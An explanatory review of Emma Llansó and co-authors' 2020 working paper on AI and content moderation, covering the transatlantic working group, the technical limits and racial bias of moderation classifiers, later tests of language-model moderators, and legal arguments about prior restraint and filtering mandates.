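# Emma Llansó and co-authors on artificial intelligence, content moderation and freedom of expression

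## The working group of 2019 and Llansó's part in it

*Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* is a working paper about the software that online services use to police and rank what people post. Emma Llansó, Joris van Hoboken, Paddy Leerssen and Jaron Harambam published it on 26 February 2020. They wrote it for the Transatlantic High Level Working Group on Content Moderation Online and Freedom of Expression, a body of politicians, academics, company executives and campaigners that met three times in 2019. Their central claim is that the law should not require services to automate moderation, because the state of the art is "neither reliable nor effective". They accept that companies may choose to use such tools, but argue that those companies should then be more open with the public about the tools and their consequences for users' speech, privacy and access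 to information.

Llansó and her co-authors acknowledge that they use "AI" loosely. In policy debates, they say, the term has become shorthand for a shifting set of techniques that runs from simple keyword filters to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. They disagree with legislators who want to make automation compulsory, but they don't oppose automation itself. Without it, they wrote, our media would come to feel like an email inbox with no spam filter.

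### Moderation, curation and liability

Content moderation means finding posts that may break the law or a site's rules, deciding whether they do, and acting on that decision. Removal is the best-known action, but a service can also label a post, show it to fewer people, or cut off the advertising income it brings its author.

Curation is the selection and ordering of what each user sees. Facebook's feed, YouTube's suggested videos and Google's search results depend on recommendation systems, software that predicts which items each person will find relevant. Llansó and colleagues devote half the paper to moderation and half to curation, but they say the line between the two is blurred. If the software ranks a post so low that nobody sees it, the author loses the audience even though the post is still online.

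Intermediary liability rules determine when a service is legally responsible for what its users post. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects services from most claims over other people's posts. The EU's e-Commerce Directive gives hosts weaker protection, which a company can lose if it knows of illegal content and fails to act. By 2019, legislators in both places were considering making this protection depend on proactive removal. Because no large service can have people read everything before it appears, a legal duty to catch bad posts in advance would in practice require services to use automated software.

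*Co-Chairs Reports of the Three Sessions of the Transatlantic Working Group* (Ness, van Eijk and Schaake) collects the three summaries that the chairs wrote between May 2019 and February 2020. In the second, Susan Ness and Nico van Eijk predicted that ending liability protection would lead companies either to remove too much lawful content or to host everything without moderating it. Both outcomes are plausible. A company that must pay damages for an illegal post it leaves up, but nothing for a lawful post it takes down, has good reason to delete doubtful cases. If liability starts only when the company knows about a post, it may prefer not to look.

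American and European law differ mainly in how much speech the state may forbid. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing most hateful or false speech, with narrow exceptions such as incitement to imminent violence and true threats. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it lets states restrict speech by law when necessary in a democratic society, such as to protect the rights of others. Many European countries make hate speech a crime, and Germany also bans Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States.

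Ness and Marietje Schaake, who co-chaired the last session, described the transatlantic difference as one of "modest degree". That seems too mild for hate speech but fits disinformation better, since much deceptive speech is legal on both sides of the Atlantic. Companies can set house rules stricter than the law, and the co-chairs regarded this as part of the companies' own right to free expression, especially in the United States. Llansó and colleagues meant their recommendations to work under both legal systems.

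### Who was in the room

The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania convened the group. Its two partners were the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands. The Dutch embassy in Washington and the Rockefeller Foundation's centre at Bellagio gave further support. Ness, a former member of the US Federal Communications Commission, co-chaired the group, first with Van Eijk, the Amsterdam institute's director, and then with Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Van Eijk left to head the Dutch committee that reviews the intelligence services.

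*Freedom and Accountability*, the Transatlantic Working Group's final report (June 2020), puts the group's membership at 28, drawn equally from Europe and North America. The printed list has 27 names, and the missing one may be van Eijk's. Members included Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia; Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security; David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression; and one executive each from Microsoft, Google and the Wikimedia Foundation. The organisers did not seek unanimity. They said they had chosen people for their ability and their willingness to work with opponents, not as delegates of their employers.

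Still, the group was likely from the start to favor a paper opposing filtering laws. It set out to reduce hate speech, extremism and online deception while protecting free expression, and its leaders wrote that they had examined laws and company practices "through a freedom-of-expression lens". Some members worked for companies that such laws would bind. The group's approval should therefore count for less than the paper's own arguments.

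Authors generally circulated draft papers before each session, members discussed them over several days, and the authors then revised them. By the end, the group had published 14 working papers and the three co-chairs' reports.

### What the co-chairs wrote about automation

The first session ran from 27 February to 3 March 2019 at Ditchley Park, a country house in England, and dealt with hate speech and violent extremism. Members studied four existing or proposed schemes:

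- Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, which holds large platforms responsible for speech that is illegal in Germany
- the EU's proposed regulation on terrorist content
- the EU's voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech
- a database through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material.

Ness and van Eijk warned about "overreliance" on automated tools. They granted that such tools had had some success in blocking child sexual abuse material and copyrighted works, but considered hate speech and disinformation harder because judging them often depends on context and intent. The tools were improving, they wrote, but still produced a significant number of false positives, which are permitted posts wrongly marked as violations. Automated removal could also act as a prior restraint, which blocks speech before publication instead of penalising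 it afterwards. Because developers train these systems on historical data, the systems can also pick up old prejudices and further exclude marginalised groups.

The co-chairs recommended human review, with enough reviewers to correct the machines' errors, and asked companies to look for bias and remove it. They also accepted that the volume of user content made automation a necessary part of any solution. They offered no evidence, such as error rates, and did not specify how many reviewers would be "an adequate number". The passage summarizes what informed people agreed on in principle over a few days, and the co-chairs noted that members might not endorse every observation in it.

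Twelve days after the session ended, a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Brittan Heller, a lawyer and member of the group, wrote a working paper that April on the companies' shared database. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, it helped explain why AI had failed to take the videos down promptly. The tools had missed violent material that nearly everyone wanted removed, which was the opposite of the failure that had most worried the co-chairs at Ditchley.

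The group met again in Santa Monica, California, from 9 to 12 May, to discuss disinformation. Automation was a side issue, but two of the observations bear on it. Ness and van Eijk reported that companies tended to remove too much, and that the total volume of content removed, the usual measure of success, was deficient. A filter that deletes thousands of lawful posts would score well by that measure. The co-chairs also advised governments to concentrate on deceptive behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts, and to leave odious but legal content alone. They compared this behaviour to spam, which companies already had the technical skill to fight, but added that some false identities protect whistle-blowers.

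The working group did not discuss artificial intelligence in full until its third session, held in mid-November 2019 in Bellagio, Italy, where it also discussed transparency and dispute resolution. In their report of 13 February 2020, Ness and Schaake repeated the Ditchley points about context and bias and developed several of them further. They wrote that data were scarcest for non-Western cultures, communities and languages, and that smaller platforms lacked the money to build and maintain screening programs. If these platforms borrowed larger companies' data sets instead, they could import a Western or Chinese bias or break privacy rules.

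Their most important addition was that legal rules that require or push platforms to over-deploy these tools risk "many false positives against legitimate speech", because a platform under such pressure will try to leave as little harmful content online as it can. Besides the danger raised at Ditchley, that people would trust the software too much, there was now also a danger that legislators would give companies a reason to use it even where they did not trust it. The co-chairs concluded that automated systems were not ready to handle all moderation without human intervention.

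That is close to the position of Llansó and colleagues, who would rule out legal mandates altogether. But it is not independent support for them, because the members had discussed a first version of the paper at Bellagio, and the co-chairs referred readers to it for details, calling it a "much-needed primer" for policy makers. The Ditchley report is better evidence that these worries were common in the group before the paper existed.

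The co-chairs included one set of figures that gives some idea of the scale, in a passage on appeals. In the third quarter of 2019, Facebook removed more than 7 million items under its hate speech rules. Users appealed 1.4 million of those decisions, and the company restored 12 per cent of the appealed items, which is about 168,000, or a little over 2 per cent of everything removed. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because many people never appeal and Facebook was judging its own decisions. The figures also do not separate the software's mistakes from those of the company's roughly 30,000 reviewers.

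### Llansó and her co-authors

Llansó belonged to the Transatlantic Working Group as director of the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit that works on civil liberties online. She is not among the eight members the group identifies as its steering committee. Her documented contribution is the AI paper, the only one of the 14 papers that carries her name.

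Van Hoboken was more involved in the group as a whole. He was a professor of law in Brussels and also worked at the Amsterdam institute. He sat on the steering committee and wrote or co-wrote four of the working papers, including a comparison of American and European speech law and a study of how to design liability rules. Leerssen, a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam who studied the governance of recommendation algorithms, was the group's senior researcher and had already co-written its analysis of NetzDG. Harambam, a sociologist who works on disinformation and conspiracy theories, was not a member, but the group thanked him among its outside experts.

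Llansó is listed first on the paper. The order is not alphabetical, so she presumably had the leading role, but Llansó and colleagues do not explain the order or say who wrote which part. Judging by their specialisms, she may have written the half on moderation, and Leerssen and Harambam the half on recommendation systems, but this is a guess. The four authors did write that the text includes many of the observations made at Bellagio and that it remains their sole responsibility. The arguments should therefore be attributed to the four of them jointly, not to the working group or CDT.

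Llansó's remarks in the meetings are not public. The sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the co-chairs' reports attribute nothing to anyone. The Transatlantic Working Group printed a group photograph from Bellagio that shows van Hoboken and Leerssen, and the caption lists Llansó among seven people "not pictured". She may have missed the session or only the photograph.

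Llansó was interested in the subject before the group formed. She had joined CDT in 2009, with a degree in anthropology from the University of Delaware and a law degree from Yale, according to a biography the National Press Foundation published when she briefed its fellows in September 2022. She was still director of the Free Expression Project then, and the foundation described her particular focus as the capabilities and limits of machine learning in moderation. She had been closely involved in drafting the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for openness and appeals in moderation. She also represented CDT on safety councils that advised Twitter and the streaming service Twitch, which gave her a closer view of company practice than most of its critics had.

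By 2024, Llansó no longer held the CDT post. Adweek's speaker page for Kate Ruane, from an event that year, names Ruane as the project's director, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute. Llansó's most recent position is less clear. Georgetown Law lists her as an adjunct professor teaching a short course on generative AI, free speech and copyright, but the undated page still describes her as the project's director, so it may be several years old.

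## What the paper said machine learning can and cannot do with speech

Llansó and colleagues wrote that, in one sense, content moderation systems contain very little true artificial intelligence. They distrusted the term because policymakers tend to use it to suggest powerful abilities without saying which process they mean. Their first recommendation was that debates about governing speech should also cover simpler tools, which is sensible because a crude filter can block as much lawful speech as a sophisticated one.

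They also separated the detection of suspect posts from the evaluation and enforcement that follow. A company can automate detection and leave the decision to its staff. A tool with the same error rate then does much less damage, because a mistake takes up a reviewer's time instead of removing a user's post.

### Tools for text

Keyword filters, the oldest of the tools, block any post that contains a word on the operator's list. Llansó and colleagues called them "notoriously overbroad and underinclusive". They block posts that quote a slur to complain about it, and let through any insult that isn't on the list.

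A classifier learns from labeled examples rather than relying on a list. To build one for hate speech through supervised learning, a research team collects thousands of posts and asks people to label each as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Training software then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible, and the model picks up features that distinguish the two groups. The model gives each new post a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more innocent posts. Because the labels are the model's only standard of hatefulness, it will repeat any consistent mistake the annotators made.

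Unsupervised learning uses text that nobody has labelled. It can produce word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a classifier that uses embeddings can treat two insults as related even if the annotators saw only one of them. But embeddings also reproduce the prejudices in the text. Llansó and colleagues cited 2016 research on an embedding that paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

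The 2020 paper's main example of a text classifier was Perspective, a toolkit from Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Some websites used it to warn people about a comment before they posted it and let them rewrite it. Perspective's developers advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". This warning is good evidence for the paper's argument, since developers have little reason to understate what their product can do. But it applies to one product at one time and did not include an error rate.

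### Tools for images

Hash matching doesn't judge what an image means. A hash function computes a short code, or fingerprint, from a file, and the software compares it with the fingerprints of files that someone has already identified, such as known child abuse images. With a simple hash, a tiny change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint, so a copy that a website has resized no longer matches. Perceptual hashing tolerates small differences. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the example Llansó and colleagues chose, works in four steps:

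1. It converts the image to black and white.
2. It resizes the image to a standard size.
3. It divides the image into a grid.
4. It calculates the fingerprint from the intensity gradient in each square, meaning the way brightness changes across it.

Two copies of a photograph that differ in size or tint have nearly the same fingerprint, and the operator decides how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match.

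Fingerprint matching only finds what is already in the database. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a CDT report on the automated analysis of images, audio and video, listed a low rate of false matches among PhotoDNA's main advantages. But a correct match can still lead to the wrong decision, because a clip of terrorist propaganda has the same fingerprint whether a recruiter or a journalist posts it.

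A new image has no fingerprint on file, so the software has to predict what the image shows. One approach to detecting nudity measured the proportion of pixels that fell within a range of colours the developers had defined as skin. Such a tool misjudges skin tones the developers neglected, and it can mistake a desert for a naked body. More advanced tools also look for faces and the arrangement of body parts, and feed all of this into a classifier. Even these can fail on the huge variety of pictures on a social network. When Tumblr banned nudity and sexual content in December 2018, its software flagged a wide range of innocent posts. Llansó and colleagues relied on a press report for this and gave no figures for how often the software was wrong.

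### Racial bias, measured

Far better measurements were available for text. Llansó and colleagues cited Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) on Perspective's faults. That paper, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people.

Sap and colleagues took two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, both labelled by paid online workers. They used a separate program to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in the dialect. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger (0.35).

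Next they trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on further tweets from the same source. The classifier from the smaller collection marked as offensive 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of such tweets in white-aligned English. For the classifier from the larger collection, which marked tweets as abusive, the corresponding figures were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought that the first classifier served black users better, because it was 94.3 per cent accurate on African American English and 87.5 per cent accurate on white-aligned English. Its accuracy was presumably higher on African American English because annotators had called most of those tweets offensive to begin with.

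The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, so its tweets were not typical. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran both classifiers on ordinary tweets. In a set of 56 million, the classifiers rated tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned tweets. In another set, whose users had reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive". This is evidence of bias only if the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, which Sap and colleagues assumed but did not test. Their examples from Perspective make the assumption easier to accept. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, 95 per cent.

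Sap and colleagues also tested a remedy. Workers rated 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the text, while others were also told its likely dialect or prompted to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text rated African American English tweets as potentially offensive to someone 42.5 per cent of the time. That fell to 33.1 per cent with the dialect prompt and 30.1 per cent with the race prompt. Sap and colleagues acknowledged that some workers may not have wanted to look prejudiced, but the result suggests that annotators make mistakes partly because they know so little about who is speaking.

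*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist, while the annotators' own race made no difference. Developers can correct for some of this bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier to ignore signs of the dialect and reported far fewer false positives, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

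### Seven limits

Llansó and colleagues listed seven technical limits of automated moderation:

- Context: whether a post breaks a rule often depends on facts outside it. Software could take account of who is speaking to whom, at a cost to privacy, but political, historical and cultural context is much harder to include.
- Unrepresentative data: developers often reuse public datasets, and their tools cannot parse the speech of groups that those datasets leave out.
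- Disagreement among annotators: if people cannot agree on what counts as hate speech, their labels give the model no consistent rule.
- Changing language: usage shifts quickly, and people whose posts a filter blocks have an extra reason to find ways around it.
- Domain specificity: a tool works best on text that resembles its training data, and less well on other sites, languages and subjects.
- Bias against underrepresented speakers: misclassifications fall most heavily on groups that the training data neglected.
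- Resources: the most sophisticated models may need too much data, energy and computing power for wide use.

The items on data, domain and bias largely describe one problem: models do badly on speech unlike the speech they learned from. People also disagree about whether speech is offensive. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, two workers agreed 76 per cent of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

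Llansó had helped draw up a similar list in *Mixed Messages?* (Duarte, Llansó and Loup, 2018), which CDT first issued in 2017. It addressed policymakers who wanted software to find hate speech or to inform immigration decisions. CDT's summary names five limits: text classifiers work reliably only within a specific domain; they can amplify social bias; they need clear definitions; their accuracy and their annotators' agreement are too low for consequential decisions; and they are easy to evade and far worse than people at parsing meaning. The 2020 list keeps nearly all of this and adds the cost of resources, but it has no separate entry for definitions. That omission seems a mistake, because better training data won't help if legislators can't say what they mean by disinformation.

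Shenkman and colleagues extended the argument to multimedia in 2021 and added two limits, explainability and measurability. Explainability is a problem because a neural network may have billions of parameters, and its intermediate steps don't correspond to reasons a moderator could give a user. Measurability is a problem because a claim such as "99.9% accuracy" can be misleading. If one post in 1,000 is terrorist propaganda, a program that approves everything is 99.9% accurate without catching any of the propaganda.

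They preferred two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the tool flags. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 pieces of propaganda, and a tool catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts. It will flag 990 pieces of propaganda and 9,990 innocent posts, so its precision is about 9 per cent.

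Companies have tended to publish numbers other than precision and recall. As the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) recalled in 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it. That figure leaves out the propaganda that stayed online and doesn't measure how many of the removals were mistakes.

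### Language models as moderators

In 2020, Llansó and colleagues treated language models as a source of text that moderators might have to handle. Their example was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on eight million web pages and at first released only in a reduced version because it feared abuse. Much larger models of the same kind are now used for moderation. An operator can give the model a written policy, a post and the surrounding conversation, and ask for a decision, without first paying people to label thousands of examples.

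This eases some of the seven limits. One model can handle many subjects and languages, so domain specificity matters less. When slang or the rules change, the operator can often rewrite the instructions instead of training a new classifier. But the instructions have to be clear, so the need for precise definitions, which the 2020 list left out, is greater than before.

Of the limits the paper described, the resource limit has held up worst. To support it, Llansó and colleagues quoted a report for the British regulator Ofcom, according to which the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought existing techniques might have reached their limits. He was criticizing image networks that needed enormous amounts of data and still struggled with rotated objects. The field has advanced greatly since then, and fairly capable moderation models now run on a single graphics processor.

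Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested two such models, a keyword list, a conventional toxicity classifier and a very small language model in 11 languages. All five systems were openly available. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. Some were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Others were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as replies that quoted an insult to condemn it. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless sentences that the system flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful ones that it missed.

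| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53 / 61 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 / 42 | 44 / 52 | 58 / 19 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41 / 15 | 43 / 50 | 23 / 72 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26 / 9 | 29 / 63 | 20 / 77 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61 / 1 | 69 / 16 | 57 / 40 |

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard beat the keyword list and the older classifier on both measures. PolyGuard missed almost no English hate speech but flagged well over half of the harmless sentences. To compare systems regardless of threshold, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each one scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average rose from 0.65 for the smallest language model to 0.81 for both larger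 ones. The larger models reached only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure.

The limits related to data and bias persist, and the gap between languages widened as the models improved. PolyGuard's developers had included Arabic and Hindi in its training, which suggests that including a language is not enough to close the gap. EFF also cites recent CDT research on four languages with little training data, which found persistent inequities in how platforms moderate them.

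Systems made modest progress on reclaimed slurs, words that a group has taken back for its own use. In the English test in 2021, four systems, two of them commercial, recognised only 18 to 40 per cent of such sentences as harmless. The smallest language model in the 2026 test recognised 48 per cent.

These results need some caution. The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary posts. The language models were built to screen requests to chatbots, not to apply a platform's hate speech rules, and they are far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may do much better. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes safety software, and they argue for judging a message more by what it does than by the words it uses, though they tested none of the company's products. The comparison between languages is probably the most reliable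 finding, because every language was tested on the same kinds of sentences.

The French results show that annotators still disagree about what is hateful, and a better model can't resolve that disagreement. All three language models did as well as native speakers in French, but only because the native speakers had called 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

Judging context has become easier only where the context is text that the operator can supply. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about a chat. The same words would be sinister from an unknown adult and harmless from a sibling planning a surprise present. According to *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, platform rules also often depend on what the author intended, which detection models are typically not designed to capture.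 A company could give its software more of the conversation and more information about the people in it, but that would mean analysing more private speech, the trade-off Llansó and colleagues described in 2020.

Language models also bring a risk that is not among the seven. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed more than 200 academic papers for its 2025 report *Algorithmic gatekeepers*. A central worry in the report is that most platforms adapt models from a handful of companies. Its main author, Marlena Wisniak, told Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* that if one developer's model treats some political view as terrorist content, every platform that builds on the model will inherit the error unless it retrains the model to fix it. When platforms used separate classifiers, one company's mistake usually affected only its own site.

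Wisniak also expects language models to do badly on protests and sudden conflicts, because these are rare in the training data. This is an informed prediction: she said she had imagined many of the possible harms herself and then checked them with engineers. Overall, she judged in 2025 that automated removal still made too many errors, both taking down acceptable posts and missing harmful ones. ECNL sees more promise in using the models to sort difficult cases for human reviewers, explain decisions to users, speed up appeals and find systematic errors.

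## The case against requiring automated moderation by law

Llansó and colleagues made two main arguments against filtering laws. The first concerns errors and bias. If a company uses a tool to delete posts, or to single out the people who wrote them for scrutiny, every false positive burdens somebody's freedom of expression, and minorities are disproportionately affected by these mistakes. The second argument would apply even to a much better tool. They wrote that software that judges a post in advance and stops it from appearing fits "the very definition of prior restraint".

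Llansó and her co-authors concluded that legislators should neither require filters nor make protection from liability depend on using them. The second point matters as much as the first because legislators can get the same result without a direct requirement, by exposing companies that don't filter to lawsuits over their users' posts.

### What makes a filter a prior restraint

In *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos (2025) traces prior restraint back to the licensing of books after the invention of printing. An official decided whether a work could appear, often without hearing the author, and could get into trouble for approving the wrong one. Such systems delay speech and make the speaker seek permission. The censor must also guess at the harm, because nobody has read the work yet.

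When an upload filter blocks a post, the user is in much the same position as the author of an unlicensed book, even though users don't have to apply for permission and most posts appear at once. The post stays blocked until she appeals and wins, and by then it may no longer be of interest. A company that is liable only for what it lets through also has reason to block posts when in doubt, as the censors who licensed books did.

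Llansó and colleagues conceded that search engines and social networks could not operate without automation, and that missed violations also harm free speech, since people who face harassment may stop posting. They accepted that companies may choose to filter, provided users have safeguards. They noted that pre-screening for spam, malware and child abuse material is widely accepted, but warned against extending that logic to other speech.

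They did not explain what sets these categories apart. Presumably context matters less when software classifies them. An image of child abuse is illegal almost regardless of who posts it, while a terrorist video may be part of a news report. If that is the reason, their objection to filtering other kinds of speech is partly about accuracy after all.

Supporters of filtering laws argue that a company is negligent if it refuses to use suitable technology that is available, and is therefore to blame for harm the technology would have prevented. Llansó and colleagues replied that deploying filters without regard for their harmful effects could be negligent too. That is a fair answer to a law that requires filters without addressing their mistakes, but a weaker one to a law that penalises both kinds of negligence, for example by requiring filters and also holding companies responsible for the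 lawful posts they block.

### Right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose people submit 10 million posts to a service and 1 per cent of them, or 100,000, break the rules. A tool catches 95 per cent of those, or 95,000, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9.9 million permitted posts, or 99,000. The tool judges about 99 per cent of all posts correctly, yet more than half of its 194,000 flags are wrong.

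An engineer could reasonably be pleased that the tool cuts the number of bad posts that go up from 100,000 to 5,000. But a court that hears the complaint of one wrongly blocked user will ask whether there was good reason to block that post, and the tool's record on the other 9,999,999 doesn't show that there was. Llansó and colleagues described this as a fundamental tension between judging tools statistically and judging them case by case, as human rights law mostly does, but they didn't resolve it.

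How the tool's mistakes affect users depends on what the service does with flagged posts. A team of 15,000 reviewers could check all 194,000 at about 13 each. If the posts stay up during review, the mistakes only create some extra work for the company. But if the service holds the posts back until someone has checked them, 99,000 innocent users have to wait.

Real figures can be read in the same two ways. Vargas Penagos cites Meta's report for the last quarter of 2024, when Facebook acted on 66.6 million items under its rules on nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed 3.1 million of these decisions, and the company restored 1.3 million items as a result, plus 92,700 that nobody had appealed. Facebook therefore reversed about 2 per cent of all its decisions, but about 42 per cent of those that users appealed. These figures cover all enforcement, including posts that people had already seen,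 so they do not measure the error rate of upload filters.

### Would better software solve the problem?

In the paper, Llansó and her co-authors recommended against mandates because of the state of the art, which they called "neither reliable nor effective". Two months later, Llansó (2020) answered policymakers and technology companies who were offering AI as the solution to harmful content. Her article in *Big Data & Society*, *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, held, as its title indicates, that greater accuracy would not cure the prior-restraint problem. Legislators therefore could not take the earlier recommendation as advice to wait a few years.

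If the tool in the example had a false-flag rate ten times lower, at 0.1 per cent, more than nine in ten of its flags would be correct. It would still block 9,900 lawful posts before anyone had heard from their authors, and it would still scan all 10 million posts, which is a form of surveillance however well the tool works. Llansó is right that no improvement in accuracy would change these features. But greater accuracy would reduce the harm they do. Wrongly blocking 9,900 posts to stop 95,000 bad ones is much less harmful than wrongly blocking 99,000, so the title somewhat overstates the case.

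In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in the same journal, Gillespie (2020) also doubted that accuracy was the main issue. Companies and governments often justify automation by pointing to the size of the platforms, which makes it look inevitable. Gillespie answered that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. One could go further than Llansó and colleagues did and argue that if a platform has grown too large to moderate without tools that silence thousands of people by mistake, that may be a reason to question its size.

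Another objection to Llansó's argument is that prior restraint is a doctrine about governments, and the First Amendment does not bind companies such as YouTube. In the United States, her argument therefore has legal force against a filtering law, but only moral force against a filter that a company adopts by choice. Vargas Penagos explains that the European Convention on Human Rights does not apply directly between private parties either, but does oblige states to protect expression from private interference. A European government may therefore have a duty to set rules even for voluntary filters.

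European judges are more tolerant of prior restraint than the 2020 paper suggests. Llansó and colleagues wrote that free expression doctrines generally prohibit it. That is true of the American Convention on Human Rights, which bans prior censorship, and nearly true of US law. But in 1991, in a case about the *Observer* and the *Guardian*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to follow the American approach and held that prior restraints need "the most careful scrutiny". In 2023 it called "a minimum degree of subsequent moderation or automatic filtering" desirable for finding clearly unlawful comments quickly. In Europe, then, the prior-restraint argument raises the standard a filtering law must meet but doesn't rule such a law out.

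Speed also matters, because the traditional alternative to prior restraint, punishing people after they speak, does little good once a massacre video has reached a million screens. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a decision holding the Estonian news site Delfi liable for hateful comments it had left online for six weeks, partly because a large commercial site can prevent or remove such comments more easily than their victims can. Two dissenting judges warned that requiring sites to remove posts at once, even posts they did not know about, would amount to blanket prior restraint.

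Speed also matters to speakers. The same court has held that even a short delay can deprive news of its value. The case for filtering in advance seems good for copies of a video that someone has already identified as a live-streamed murder. It is much weaker for new material, which software can check within minutes of publication.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, questions whether individual mistakes are the right thing to measure. Her *Governing Online Speech* (2021) describes a shift away from "posts-as-trumps", an approach that considers only the speech interest in each post. Under proportionality, platforms now weigh that interest against other interests of society. Under probability, they accept that enforcement at this scale will always involve mistakes, so rule-makers have to decide which kind they prefer. On this view, the 99,000 wrongful flags prove little until someone compares them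 with the harm the tool prevents and the mistakes any alternative would make.

This seems right, though incomplete, and it weakens any argument that only points to wrongly deleted posts. But it also gives a good reason to oppose many filtering laws. A law that fines companies for missed violations, and never for wrongful removals, favors wrongful removals, usually without anyone having estimated how many there will be.

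### Spring 2020

The pandemic provided a rough test of the paper's argument within weeks of its publication. In March 2020, the large platforms sent many human moderators home and relied more heavily on software.

YouTube's own figures give the clearest before-and-after comparison. It removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and about 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000. Uploaders won about a quarter of their appeals before the change and about half after it.

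Elsewhere, moderation both missed harmful content and blocked legitimate content. First Draft's *AI won't solve the problem of moderating audiovisual media* reports more child pornography after Facebook sent its moderators home. Platforms also blocked many news stories about COVID-19 as spam, according to *The Role of Censorship in Late Modern Societies*, a 2020 journal introduction. Users apparently could not challenge this because so few moderators were available.

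This is decent evidence that the tools of 2020 could not replace people. It's weaker evidence of how well the tools could work, because YouTube had deliberately accepted lower accuracy in order to miss less harmful material. Fewer than 3 per cent of the removals led to an appeal, so the true number of mistakes is unknown. YouTube was short of reviewers and worried about harmful content, so it chose to remove too much. A company facing fines for whatever its filter missed would have the same incentive.

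### Copyright: filters in all but name

The EU had already passed one law of the kind the paper opposed. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they obtain a licence or make "best efforts" to block works that the owners have identified. During the final debate, the Commission's vice-president, Andrus Ansip, pointed out that the text did not mention upload filters and that big platforms were using them anyway. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the provision.

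In 2022, as Vargas Penagos recounts, the court accepted that a platform with many uploads may have to filter them, and that this limits freedom of expression. But it upheld Article 17 because of the safeguards around it. Platforms need only make best efforts to block infringing works, but they must succeed in keeping lawful content available. Quotation, criticism and parody remain lawful, and the Commission's non-binding guidance limits blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads.

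The judges accepted much of the paper's reasoning but rejected its conclusion. They addressed the negligence dispute by making platforms responsible for both kinds of mistake, at least in principle. No filter is likely to meet that standard, because recognising a song is far easier than recognising a parody. People can also exploit this weakness. In 2021 a police officer in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song while activists filmed him, and told them he knew the recording couldn't go on YouTube.

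### Where the EU held back

EU legislators moved towards the paper's position on terrorist content. The Commission's 2018 proposal would have let authorities impose automated detection on a company. The regulation adopted in 2021 requires platforms to remove an item within an hour of an official order, and requires those with a terrorist content problem to take further measures. But it bars authorities from requiring platforms to use automated tools.

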